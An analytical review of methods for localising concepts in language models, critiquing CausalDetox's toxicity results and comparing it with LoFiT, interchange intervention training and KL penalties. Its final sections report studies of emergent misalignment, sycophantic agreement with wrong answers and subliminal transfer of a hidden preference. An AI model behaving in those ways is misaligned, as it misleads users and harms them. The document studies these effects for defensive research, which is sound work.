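### Toxicity after training

To test the tuned model, the researchers had it continue prompts from ToxiGen and scored the continuations with Detoxify, where lower scores mean less toxic text. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 to 2. The table also has results for steering the selected heads of the original model towards polite text.

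| LLaMA-3-8B on ToxiGen | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 1.50 |
| 18 heads tuned | 0.2200 | 12.60 | 1.48 |
| 36 heads tuned | 0.2305 | 13.58 | 1.43 |
| 18 heads steered, not tuned | 0.2381 | 12.88 | 1.83 |
| 36 heads steered, not tuned | 0.1829 | 13.02 | 1.74 |
| 18 heads tuned and steered | 0.2011 | 14.19 | 1.46 |
| 36 heads tuned and steered | 0.1689 | 13.02 | 1.40 |

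Tuning 18 heads lowered toxicity by 0.030, which is less than the reported spread of ±0.034 in the original model's score. Part of that spread may come from one half of the data having more provocative prompts than the other. This would affect the original and tuned models alike, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could still detect a small improvement. But the paper reports no such comparison, no spread for the tuned models and no repeated training runs, so the reduction could easily be noise.

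Another reason for doubt is that tuning 36 heads lowered toxicity by a third less than tuning 18. If the training worked as intended, we might expect the additional heads to lower toxicity further, or at least not to raise it.

Steering had a larger effect than tuning with 36 heads. CausalDetox argues that fine-tuning captures most of the potential gain, but supports this by comparing the tuned 18-head model, at 0.2200, with the tuned and steered 36-head model, at 0.1689. Tuning accounts for 0.019 of the total fall of 0.081 in the 36-head model, or about 24%, and for about 61% of a smaller fall in the 18-head model.

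These results allow a rough check on whether tuning concentrated toxicity in the selected heads. If it had, steering those heads should remove more toxicity after tuning than before. With 18 heads, steering lowered the score by 0.012 before tuning and 0.019 after. With 36 heads, it lowered the score by 0.067 before and 0.062 after. There is no consistent increase, and both changes are small compared with the spread.

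Even if steering clearly worked better after fine-tuning, the result would be hard to interpret. The steering formula multiplies the average difference between polite and toxic activations by their standard deviation. If tuning doubled a head's activations and the researchers then recomputed the steering vector, steering would change the activations by four times as much, and it could work better for that reason alone.

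Tuning 36 heads before steering them lowered toxicity by a further 0.014, but fluency fell from 1.74 to 1.40. This loss is also uncertain because the fluency scores have large spreads, at ±0.36 for the original model and ±0.26 for the steered one. Wang and colleagues got almost the same toxicity without any training by using what they call local intervention, which bases the steering vector mainly on the 256 pairs most similar to each prompt. With 36 heads, this gave a toxicity of 0.1728 and a fluency of 1.69.

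Perplexity changed little with tuning, which is some evidence that tuning preserved the model's fluency. But the paper describes the measure in two ways. According to the main text, the base model computes perplexity, while according to the appendix, the model that generated the text does. If the appendix is right, a steady value would show only that the tuned model assigns high probability to its own output. With steering on 36 heads, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 51.4% to 46.7%. The researchers report no such test for the tuned model.

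### Transfer to other datasets

The researchers also tested the ToxiGen-tuned model on Implicit Hate and ParaDetox. They steered it in every test, so the relevant comparison is with the original model steered by vectors from ToxiGen.

| Test data | Heads | Steering strength | Original | Steered only | Tuned and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate | 18 | 5 | 0.2985 | 0.2758 | 0.2436 |
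| Implicit Hate | 36 | 5 | 0.2985 | 0.2163 | 0.2054 |
| ParaDetox | 18 | 10 | 0.4751 | 0.2993 | 0.3134 |
| ParaDetox | 36 | 5 | 0.4751 | 0.3634 | 0.3591 |

Tuning reduced toxicity in three of the four cases, by 0.004 to 0.032, and increased it by 0.014 in the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning unlearned toxic concepts that generalise across kinds of hate speech. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that steering transfers between datasets and still works after tuning. Finding out whether the training itself transfers would require testing the tuned model without steering.

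### Where toxicity sits before and after training

The best evidence that the selected heads matter comes from ablating them in the original LLaMA-3-8B. CausalDetox compares ablating heads in order of PNS score with ablating them in order of probe accuracy. The percentages below are changes from the original toxicity of 0.2499.

| Heads ablated | PNS: toxicity | PNS: perplexity | Probe: toxicity | Probe: perplexity |
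|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6.9% | 12.94 | −2.2% | 18.95 |
| 12 | −10.0% | 14.01 | +3.1% | 17.88 |
| 24 | −12.8% | 15.40 | −5.1% | 16.18 |
| 36 | −16.4% | 16.09 | −4.3% | 30.53 |

As the researchers ablated more heads, toxicity fell steadily with the PNS ranking and erratically with the probe ranking, which also raised perplexity much more. This is evidence for the method, since the two rankings might have been nearly the same if the context adjustment did nothing. Ablating 36 PNS-selected heads still raised perplexity by 24%, and the researchers did not ablate random heads for comparison.

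CausalDetox did include random heads in a steering experiment. With the local vectors described above, steering 36 random heads lowered toxicity by only 2.1%, to 0.2446. Steering probe-selected heads lowered it to 0.2041, and steering PNS-selected heads lowered it to 0.1728. The choice of heads clearly affects how well steering works in this model.

Neither experiment used the tuned model. Ablating 36 heads before training left about 84% of the original toxicity, so either most of it did not depend on those heads or the rest of the network compensated for their loss. If fine-tuning concentrated toxicity in those heads, the same ablation should remove a much larger share afterwards. The researchers already had the code and the ranking, so this test would have been simple to run. A fuller test would also ablate heads outside the selection, which should reduce toxicity less after fine-tuning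 than before.

CausalDetox's only evidence about the inside of the tuned model is a plot of head 6 in layer 9. The plot uses t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together. Toxic and non-toxic inputs look more clearly separated after tuning. However, distances between groups in t-SNE plots are unreliable, and the objective rewards greater separation inside the selected heads. The plot suggests that training affected this head as intended, but it doesn't show what happened in the other heads or whether the model now relies on this one more than before.

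CausalDetox is unclear about what the training is meant to achieve. It says that training concentrates the causal responsibility for toxicity in the selected heads, but also that training disentangles toxicity from those heads and permanently unlearns it. If the first description is right, toxicity should depend on the heads more than before, and ablating them should have a larger effect. If the second is right, the heads should no longer contribute to toxicity, and ablating them should have hardly any effect. The paper doesn't report this ablation, which would distinguish the two.

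"Permanently" is also stronger than the evidence supports. The change is in the weights, so it lasts without steering, but Wang and colleagues did not train the tuned model further and measure it again. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the lower toxicity or the location of the concept would persist through further training.

### Why the output might become less toxic

The objective rewards heads for distinguishing toxic text from polite text. It is unclear why this should reduce the toxicity of the model's output, since a head that recognises toxicity more clearly might equally help the model continue a toxic prompt in the same tone.

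Wang and colleagues say training makes the model safer even without steering because it isolates toxicity from harmless features of language. Isolation would explain why later steering becomes more precise, but not why toxicity falls without steering, because a signal can become easier to separate from others without becoming weaker.

Alternatively, the model may use the signal to avoid toxicity. The models tested were instruction-tuned, and such models have usually been trained to avoid offensive replies. A clearer internal signal that the prompt is toxic may make them more likely to change the subject or disagree. But if the selected heads mainly helped the model avoid toxicity, ablating them in the original model should have increased toxicity, and ablating them reduced it. Some of the heads may still work this way.

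A simpler possibility is that tuning partly disables the heads. The later layers were trained together with the heads' original outputs, and most of them stay frozen while those outputs change. They may respond less well to the new outputs, which would weaken the heads' effect. Tuning 18 heads gave a toxicity of 0.2200, which fits this explanation because it lies between the results of ablating 12 heads (0.2250) and 24 heads (0.2179). Stable perplexity suggests that tuning did not damage the model broadly, but these particular heads could still have lost some function.

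Two further experiments could separate these explanations. One would apply the same training to 18 random heads, and the other would train the selected heads with shuffled toxicity labels. If toxicity fell as much with shuffled labels, the fall would come from disturbing the heads, not from anything they had learned about toxicity. The researchers used random heads and shuffled pairs as controls for local steering, but not for fine-tuning.

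In the control with shuffled pairs, shuffling the polite texts brought toxicity back to 0.2482. CausalDetox attributes this to breaking the match between each toxic text and its paraphrase. But its formula for the vector takes a plain average of the paired differences, which rearranging the same polite texts cannot change. For the vector to change, the control must have used either polite texts from outside the retrieved pairs or a weighted average.

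### Other models

The steering results are broader than the fine-tuning result. Steering PNS-selected heads gave lower toxicity than steering probe-selected heads in all 12 combinations of four models (Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B) and three datasets. The largest difference was 0.053, and several of the others were smaller than the reported spreads. Two of the paper's authors also blindly rated 60 LLaMA-3-8B outputs per method. Average toxicity was 0.184 when steering PNS-selected heads, 0.203 when steering probe-selected heads, and 0.240 for the original model. The drop from 0.240 to 0.184 is equivalent to about three outputs in 60.

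Steering had almost no effect on Vicuna-13B, the one larger model tested. Its toxicity score started at 0.2127 and ranged from 0.2038 to 0.2151 across four settings, so one setting made it slightly more toxic. Wang and colleagues cite these results as confirmation that the method generalises to larger models, but the results are closer to a failure. These results and the weak effects of intervening on heads at 70 billion parameters are reasons to expect less from head selection as models grow. Nobody has reported PNS fine-tuning on a model larger than eight billion parameters in this line of experiments.

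### LoFiT: choosing where to train

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) trains only a few heads on truthfulness and reasoning tasks, without trying to concentrate a concept in them. It uses at most 500 training examples per task. Like CausalDetox, it selects heads and then trains them, but both steps use the ordinary loss on the model's answers.

The first step freezes the model and gives each head a vector of scaling factors $A$, which changes the head's output $z$ to $(1+A)\odot z$, where $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. It then trains these factors on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. The heads with the largest factors are the ones that most need to change for the task. The second step discards the scaling factors, keeps the top 3% of heads, and trains one offset vector $v$ for each, so that $z$ becomes $z + v$.

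On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Yin and colleagues' training raised Llama 2-7B's accuracy on one multiple-choice measure from 28.4% to 58.1%. Steering 3% of the heads, selected with probes, raised it to 33.4%. They also found that their training beat ordinary steering when both used the probe-selected heads, so the advantage did not depend only on better selection. Selection still had some effect, because heads chosen for one task worked less well on another.

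The two methods restrict training to a similar share of the model, but their objectives differ. LoFiT trains for better answers, however the heads produce them. Its offset is the same for every input, so it cannot by itself encode whether a particular statement is true. The offset changes the model's behaviour by acting on a few heads, while the knowledge the model uses can remain anywhere in the network. CausalDetox instead trains the heads to encode toxicity, and its objective does not specify how the answers should change.

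LoFiT would therefore be a useful baseline for CausalDetox. A researcher could train the same 18 heads with an ordinary loss on polite continuations. If toxicity fell as much, detoxification would not require the PNS objective. The objective could then be justified only if it concentrated the concept in those heads, and researchers would have to ablate the heads after training to show this.

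## Interchange intervention training: assigning a concept to chosen hidden units

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which trains a model to use a concept carried by hidden units the experimenter chooses. The experimenter copies those units' activations from one input into the model's run on another. Training then adjusts the model until its output changes as it would if only the concept had changed. The newer CausalDetox instead trains heads to distinguish toxic text from polite text, whether or not the rest of the model uses the distinction.

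### Two restaurant reviews

Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and predicts a rating. It gives one star to start with, two more for good food and two more for good service. We want a group of hidden units, F, to carry its judgement of the food. The base review is "The pasta was delicious, but our waiter ignored us", and the source review is "The soup was cold, but the staff were lovely". Both get three stars. One training step works as follows:

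1. Run the model on the source review and record the activations of F.
2. Run the model on the base review, but replace the activations of F with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the rating for bad food and bad service, which is one star.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The rating after the swap depends on what F carries:

| What F carries | Rating after the swap |
|---|---|
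| all of the food judgement and nothing else | 1 (the target) |
| half of the food judgement, with the rest elsewhere | 2 |
| neither judgement | 3 |
| both judgements | 3 |

Other pairs distinguish the last two cases. With a source review that criticised both food and service, the swap would give three stars if F carried neither judgement and one star if it carried both.

Let $N_\theta(b;\,F \leftarrow F(s))$ be the model's output on base $b$ when F has its activations from source $s$, and let $y_{b,s}$ be the correct output for $b$ with the concept changed to its value in $s$. The loss is

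$$L_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_{b,s},\; N_\theta(b;\,F \leftarrow F(s))\big)$$

In Geiger and colleagues' experiments, a small hand-written program computes $y_{b,s}$. The gradient flows back through the layers that use F, then through the copied activations into the layers that computed F on the source. Each update therefore changes both how the model encodes the concept in F and how later layers use it. CausalDetox updates only the selected heads, so later layers cannot adapt to them.

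### Right answers from the wrong units

A model can answer every question correctly without representing a concept where the experimenter wants it. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. Each of its two hidden units should represent one input, but also responds slightly to the other input. The network adds the two units' values and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.

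Suppose the base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, false), and the first unit's value is copied from the source run into the base run. Both units should now represent "true", but the copied unit contributes 0.45 and the other 0.50, so the total is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". The network is right on all four possible inputs but on only 26 of the 32 possible swaps. This share, 81.25%, is its interchange intervention accuracy. A single IIT update raised it to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

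The same gap appeared when the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They wanted the hidden vector at one verb's position to encode the logical relation between the two verb phrases. When they chose a vector in layer 6 or later, IIT brought both ordinary and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Ordinary training on extra sentences made by swapping verb phrases in the text also produced perfect answers, but interchange accuracy stayed very low.

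Geiger and colleagues also compared IIT with an objective closer to CausalDetox's, which trains the network so that linear classifiers can predict the concept from the chosen units. In one task, a network receives images of four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three it should output. On training images, interchange accuracy was 88.8% with ordinary training, 89.4% with the classifiers and 99.0% with IIT. On test images with digit combinations absent from training, the figures were 20.6%, 20.5% and 94.9%.

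In a navigation task, however, the classifiers raised interchange accuracy on new colour combinations from 44% to 68%, close to IIT's 71%. Training units to encode a concept can therefore make the model use them, but not reliably.

### What other units can still carry

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair, swapping the chosen units affects the output exactly as changing the concept in the program would. The food judgement then can have no net effect through units outside F, as long as F has values that occur on real reviews. If half of the judgement bypassed F, the swap in the example would give two stars instead of one.

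The concept can still be present in units outside the chosen set. IIT never swaps those units, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Suppose one of them adds a star for good food and another subtracts it. The two cancel out in every IIT swap, so the loss can be zero, but swapping either one alone changes the rating. Another unit might hold a spare copy of the concept that later layers use only when somebody sets F to zero. IIT does not test for this, so a developer who deletes F could find that the concept still works.

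Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which penalises any change in the output when they swap a unit outside the chosen set. They tested this "strict" version on small transformers trained for 16 algorithmic tasks. Some outside units had much larger effects than they should have under plain IIT, and the strict version made the effects of outside units much smaller. The added loss only covers the task's own inputs, so outside units may still affect the output on other text.

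A large effect from a swap can also be misleading. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined methods that search a frozen model for the part to swap. On movie reviews, swapping one learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B's final state moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, this happens only when the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than to maximise the effect. Although they studied finding a location rather than creating one, swapping the whole layer would be a useful comparison after IIT too.

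### Causal proxy models

Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) apply IIT to real reviews in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*. They use CEBaB, a dataset built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Human writers edited the reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambience, and tried to leave everything else alone. No simple program can rate free text, so the targets are the outputs of an existing sentiment classifier, $N$, on the edited reviews.

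The proxy model, $P$, starts as a copy of $N$. For an original review $x$, its edited version $\tilde{x}$ and a source review $s$ that has the new opinion, the swap loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{swap}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\; P(x;\,H \leftarrow H(s))\big),$$

where $H$ is the group of units assigned to the concept and CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far $P$'s predicted probabilities are from $N$'s. During this step $P$ does not read $\tilde{x}$, so it can get information about the changed opinion only through $H$.

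A second term keeps the proxy's ordinary outputs close to the original's:

$$L_{\mathrm{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(N(x),\; P(x)\big)$$

Because $N$ is frozen, this differs from a KL penalty only by a constant. The swap loss has three times the weight of the mimic term. A third term trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from the units assigned to that concept.

In BERT, each of the four concepts is assigned 192 of the 768 units in the first token's vector at layer 10. This location is narrow because it is one position in one layer, but the four concepts together fill the whole vector. Smaller groups of units worked less well.

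Wu and colleagues measured the distance between the proxy's output after a swap and $N$'s output on the edited review. Lower is better.

| Model | Before training | Trained without the swap loss | Trained with all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

These results compare the chosen units before and after fine-tuning, which CausalDetox does not do, and they are good evidence that fine-tuning can make a few units control a concept's effect. Training the units to encode the concept's label, as in the middle column, had almost no effect. The content of the swap also matters, because RoBERTa's error rose to 0.72 when the researchers chose source reviews at random.

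The mimic term seems to have worked, but the evidence for it is weaker. On a standard score for predicting the five star ratings, BERT went from 0.70 to 0.69, RoBERTa from 0.70 to 0.71 and GPT-2 from 0.65 to 0.68. However, two classifiers can have the same score and still disagree on many reviews. These models also only classify reviews, so the scores are little evidence of general language ability. The researchers did not test training without the mimic term. When they removed the swap loss and kept the mimic term, RoBERTa's score fell to 0.39, so the term did not guarantee stable behaviour, possibly because they chose when to stop training by how well swaps worked, not by ordinary accuracy.

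### Testing where the concepts sit

To test localisation, Wu and colleagues traced how each word influences the rating through one concept's units at a time. Their example review complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In the table, a positive number means a concept's units push the prediction towards a positive rating, so the numbers should be negative for ambience and noise and positive for food and service.

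| BERT model | Ambience | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Trained without the swap loss | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Trained without the label classifier | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Trained with all three terms | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

The model trained without the label classifier got all four signs right. "Loud" was the word that counted most against the restaurant through the noise units, while "friendly" and "waiter" counted most in its favour through the service units. "Delicious" also had an influence through the service units, even though it describes food.

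The paper concludes that only IIT produces localised representations, but it shows results for only one sentence and gives no average over the test set. On that sentence, the food score has the wrong sign under the full method, which gave the best swap results. In an appendix that follows the same sentence through training, the food score was +0.66 after one epoch (one pass through the training data), +1.54 after two and +0.62 after six, but −0.88 in the final selected model. The units assigned to food therefore did not have a stable role in this prediction, even with the swap loss active. The test also traces influence only through the chosen units, so it cannot show how much of the concept bypasses them.

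Another experiment tried to remove the food judgement by copying in activations from reviews that don't mention food. This weakened the correlation between the food label and BERT's predicted rating by 57.5%. Restaurants with good food may also tend to have good service, so the remaining correlation does not prove that the food judgement was also represented elsewhere in BERT. The correlations for other concepts changed too, a side effect that Wu and colleagues suggest future work should reduce.

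### What IIT demands that PNS does not

Wang and colleagues maximise a PNS score, which measures a statistical association between activations and labels, whereas IIT trains the model to produce a particular output after a swap. In the invented model described earlier, either head A or head B alone is enough to make the continuation toxic. Tripling A's signal raised A's PNS score but did not make the output depend on A.

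With IIT, we would copy A's value of 0 from a polite source prompt into the run on a toxic prompt. B would still add 1, so the continuation would stay toxic although the target is polite. The loss would remain high until training reduced B's contribution or made the later neuron ignore it.

To meet this stricter demand, somebody has to supply the correct output for each swap, and the quality of those outputs affects the results. When Wu and colleagues replaced human edits with existing reviews that matched on the other three concepts, BERT's error in the direction of the predicted change, measured as cosine distance, rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

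For toxicity, the target could be the original model's next-token probabilities after a polite paraphrase. But a paraphrase also changes the likely next words in ways unrelated to toxicity, and the heads might learn to carry those differences too. Choosing where to swap is also harder, because a generating model uses its heads at every token and two texts of different lengths have no obvious matching positions. The review classifiers avoid this second problem because they need a swap at only one position.

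### Recent uses and further training

Most recent work with interchange objectives has other aims. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT to forecast blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, and notes that results can depend on how the experimenter assigns units to variables. *CAuSE* (2025) uses an IIT loss to explain classifiers that process images and text.

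*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) use swaps to learn which part of a model's activations to change. The second paper then steers within that part without needing a source text.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether training can place a concept in chosen neurons. It describes an image classifier trained with a related intervention loss but no loss for encoding concept labels. The neurons used for the interventions still came to track their assigned concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8% (50% is chance). Training a network to use certain neurons for a concept can therefore also make the concept readable from them. No experiment appears to have used IIT to concentrate toxicity in a generative language model.

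Neither Geiger and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report training a finished model further without the swap loss and then repeating the swaps. Their results show that training can make a concept act through chosen units, but not whether it would still do so after ordinary fine-tuning.

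## The KL penalty: what it preserves and what it leaves free

CausalDetox and the causal proxy models both combine an objective for the concept with a second term that keeps the trained model's outputs close to the original's. In generative language models, this term is usually a KL penalty. Experiments show that the penalty can limit how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, at least on texts similar to those used to compute it. But the penalty depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't concentrate a concept in chosen components or keep the concept there.

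### KL divergence in both directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the tuned model's probability, the two directions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

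Both are zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token, and positive otherwise. Each averages a log-ratio of the models' token probabilities. The first, often called forward KL, weights the average by the reference model's probabilities, and the second, reverse KL, weights it by the tuned model's.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third token contributes nothing, because its probability has not changed. From tuned to reference, the divergence is

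$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} \approx -0.0925 + 0.1216 \approx 0.029 \text{ nats},$$

and in the other direction it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.1079 - 0.0811 \approx 0.027 \text{ nats}.$$

The two results are close because the change is small, but they differ more when the tuned model stops using a token. Suppose the reference model gives an insult a probability of 0.1, and training lowers this to 0.001 while every other token gains in proportion. Forward KL is then 0.37 nats and reverse KL is 0.10. If the insult's probability falls to zero, forward KL is infinite but reverse KL is only 0.105. A forward penalty therefore resists detoxification much more strongly, provided the penalty texts include places where the original model might produce an insult. Wang and colleagues do not specify which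 direction CausalDetox uses.

### The full loss

With a forward penalty, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{concept}}(\theta) + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $L_{\text{concept}}$ is the objective for the concept, $p_0$ is the frozen reference model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The experimenter chooses the weight $\lambda$ and the collection of texts $D$. At every position in a text, both models predict the next token, and the penalty averages the divergence between their predictions. It starts at zero, because the two models are identical before training.

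The KL penalty became standard in fine-tuning from human preferences, where a model trained to maximise a learned score can drift towards text that exploits the score's flaws. Researchers added the penalty to stabilise training and prevent this exploitation, and later noticed that it also reduced forgetting, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal recount in *RL's Razor* (2025).

The model changes in unintended ways if $\lambda$ is too low, and does not learn what it should if $\lambda$ is too high. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. They told a teacher model to love an animal, had it write solutions to school mathematics problems, and removed every solution that mentioned the animal. A student model trained on the remaining solutions often became better at mathematics but also more likely to name that animal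 as its favourite.

Yanagisawa and colleagues added a KL penalty to the student's training and tried six weights between 0.0001 and 10. At the highest weights, the student learned less mathematics. As they lowered the weight, mathematics accuracy recovered first and began to level off, while the preference for the animal kept growing. A middle range of weights therefore preserved most of the intended learning and blocked much of the unintended learning. These values do not carry over directly to other experiments, because the loss flattens both models' probabilities before comparing them and multiplies the result by four. A weight of 1 in this loss is therefore not the same as a weight of 1 in the formula above.

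The KL penalty hinders learning more severely when the new task contradicts what the reference model learned. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a model on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean division. The model solved 30% to 38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after fine-tuning with a KL penalty, which was no better than before training.

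The penalty did no such harm when Kaczér and colleagues trained on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model scored 0% on these, the ordinarily tuned model 41.6% and the penalised model 44.6%. One possible explanation is that the Faroese answers are extracts from a passage in the prompt, so the reference model may already assign them fairly high probability once the format is right. On the swapped algebra, it confidently predicts a different answer. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks resemble the algebra case.

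### A concept can move at zero KL

In the invented model from earlier, heads A and B each add 1 on a toxic prompt, and either is enough to make the continuation toxic. The table shows two ways training could rearrange the heads without changing the total. On polite prompts, both heads still add 0.

| Arrangement | A adds | B adds | Total | KL from original | Continuation after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
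| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | toxic |
| Concentrated in A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | polite |
| Moved to B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | toxic |

The three models have identical outputs on every prompt, so the KL penalty is zero for all of them, whichever direction of KL we use and however many texts we sample. The penalty therefore neither prevents nor encourages localising a concept in A. Any pressure towards A has to come from the concept objective or from restricting which weights can change.

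The same applies after the concept objective ends. The penalty would not push the concept from A to B, because its gradient is zero in all three arrangements. But it also would not prevent later training on another task from moving the concept, as long as the outputs stayed the same.

Networks with more parts than this example can also differ internally while their outputs nearly agree. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for the class of models it studies, a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar internal representations. It also reports image classifiers that perform about equally well but have dissimilar representations. A fine-tuned model starts from the reference model's weights, so it may stay more similar to the reference than a small KL divergence alone guarantees, but an experimenter has to measure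 whether it does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) separately measures output drift and how well task-relevant circuits survive training.

Training could also penalise changes in the model's activations. LDIFS does this by penalising the squared distance between the tuned and original models' residual streams, which Kaczér and colleagues compute at every fifth layer. However, if A and B are in the same layer, all three arrangements in the table give the same residual stream after that layer, because the stream receives only the sum of the heads' outputs. The LDIFS penalty would then be zero too. To fix the concept's location, the penalty would have to apply to each head separately, or training would have to include the swaps used in interchange intervention training, which change the continuation only if the concept is concentrated in A.

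### Abilities outside the sampled texts

The penalty protects outputs only on texts that resemble $D$. If $D$ consists of English restaurant reviews, a model could lose its ability to write Python or French with almost no increase in the loss. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between the old and new models on texts from an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. A penalty on texts from the new task can prevent forgetting only if those texts are close enough to the old ones.

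Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found a similar dependence on topic in an experiment on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistake. They trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, every answer a user proposed was correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The trained model became more likely to confirm wrong answers too, including some about capital cities and medicine. The researchers then tried to prevent this with examples in which the assistant corrects a user. Corrections about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on that topic, but corrections about more distant topics did not. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the uncertainty was large.

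Even within $D$, a large change can have little effect on the average KL if it happens rarely. In the earlier example, cutting an insult's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 gave a forward KL of 0.37 nats. If the chance to use that insult arises at one token in a thousand, the change adds only 0.00037 nats to the average. This helps with detoxification, but it also means that a rare harmless ability could disappear with an equally small penalty.

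Choosing the penalty texts $D$ is difficult when the concept is toxicity. If $D$ contains toxic prompts with the original model's predictions as the target, the penalty discourages the model from becoming less toxic. That suits a developer who wants to concentrate toxicity first and delete it later, since the first step need not change the outputs. If $D$ contains only polite prose, the model can become less toxic freely, but the penalty doesn't protect its ability to understand slang, quote an insult in a news report or classify abusive messages for a moderator. Wang and colleagues wanted their training to make outputs less toxic, so the loss of these abilities is the damage to look for in their model, and perplexity on ordinary text would not detect it.

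### Confining what a model learns

Research on emergent misalignment provides the clearest demonstrations of what KL penalties can do. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as subtly bad medical advice, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Several groups have tried to let a model learn the narrow behaviour without the general one. They aim to confine a behaviour to a topic rather than a concept to a component, and they do not test where in the network either behaviour is located.

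Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty at a weight of 0.1. Each dataset provided 5,400 training examples. GPT-4o-mini then judged the tuned models' answers to 24 general questions and to 30 questions from the training topic. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Topic, no penalty | Topic, KL penalty |
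|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The KL penalty removed 90% to 92% of the general misalignment, but also 31% to 62% of the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The reduction in narrow behaviour is unsurprising, because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the harmful training data. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from departing from the original model's predictions on the same harmful answers it was being trained to give. Each figure comes from a single training run, although the pattern was similar in a model with 32 billion parameters.

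Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, but instead computed the KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The penalty gave a better balance between learning the bad advice and behaving well elsewhere than adding those examples to the training data did. It also did better than more elaborate methods, including one that penalised changes in the model's internal representations.

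What the penalty constrains therefore depends largely on the texts used to compute it. For a concept such as toxicity, this suggests using text where the concept should have no influence and excluding text where the training is meant to change the output.

### When the penalty stops

A penalty applies only during training, so a later developer may fine-tune the model without it. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that minimal training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to generalise. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment is an easier solution than narrow misalignment, because it requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. If so, the penalty had kept the model at a solution that training without it tends to leave.

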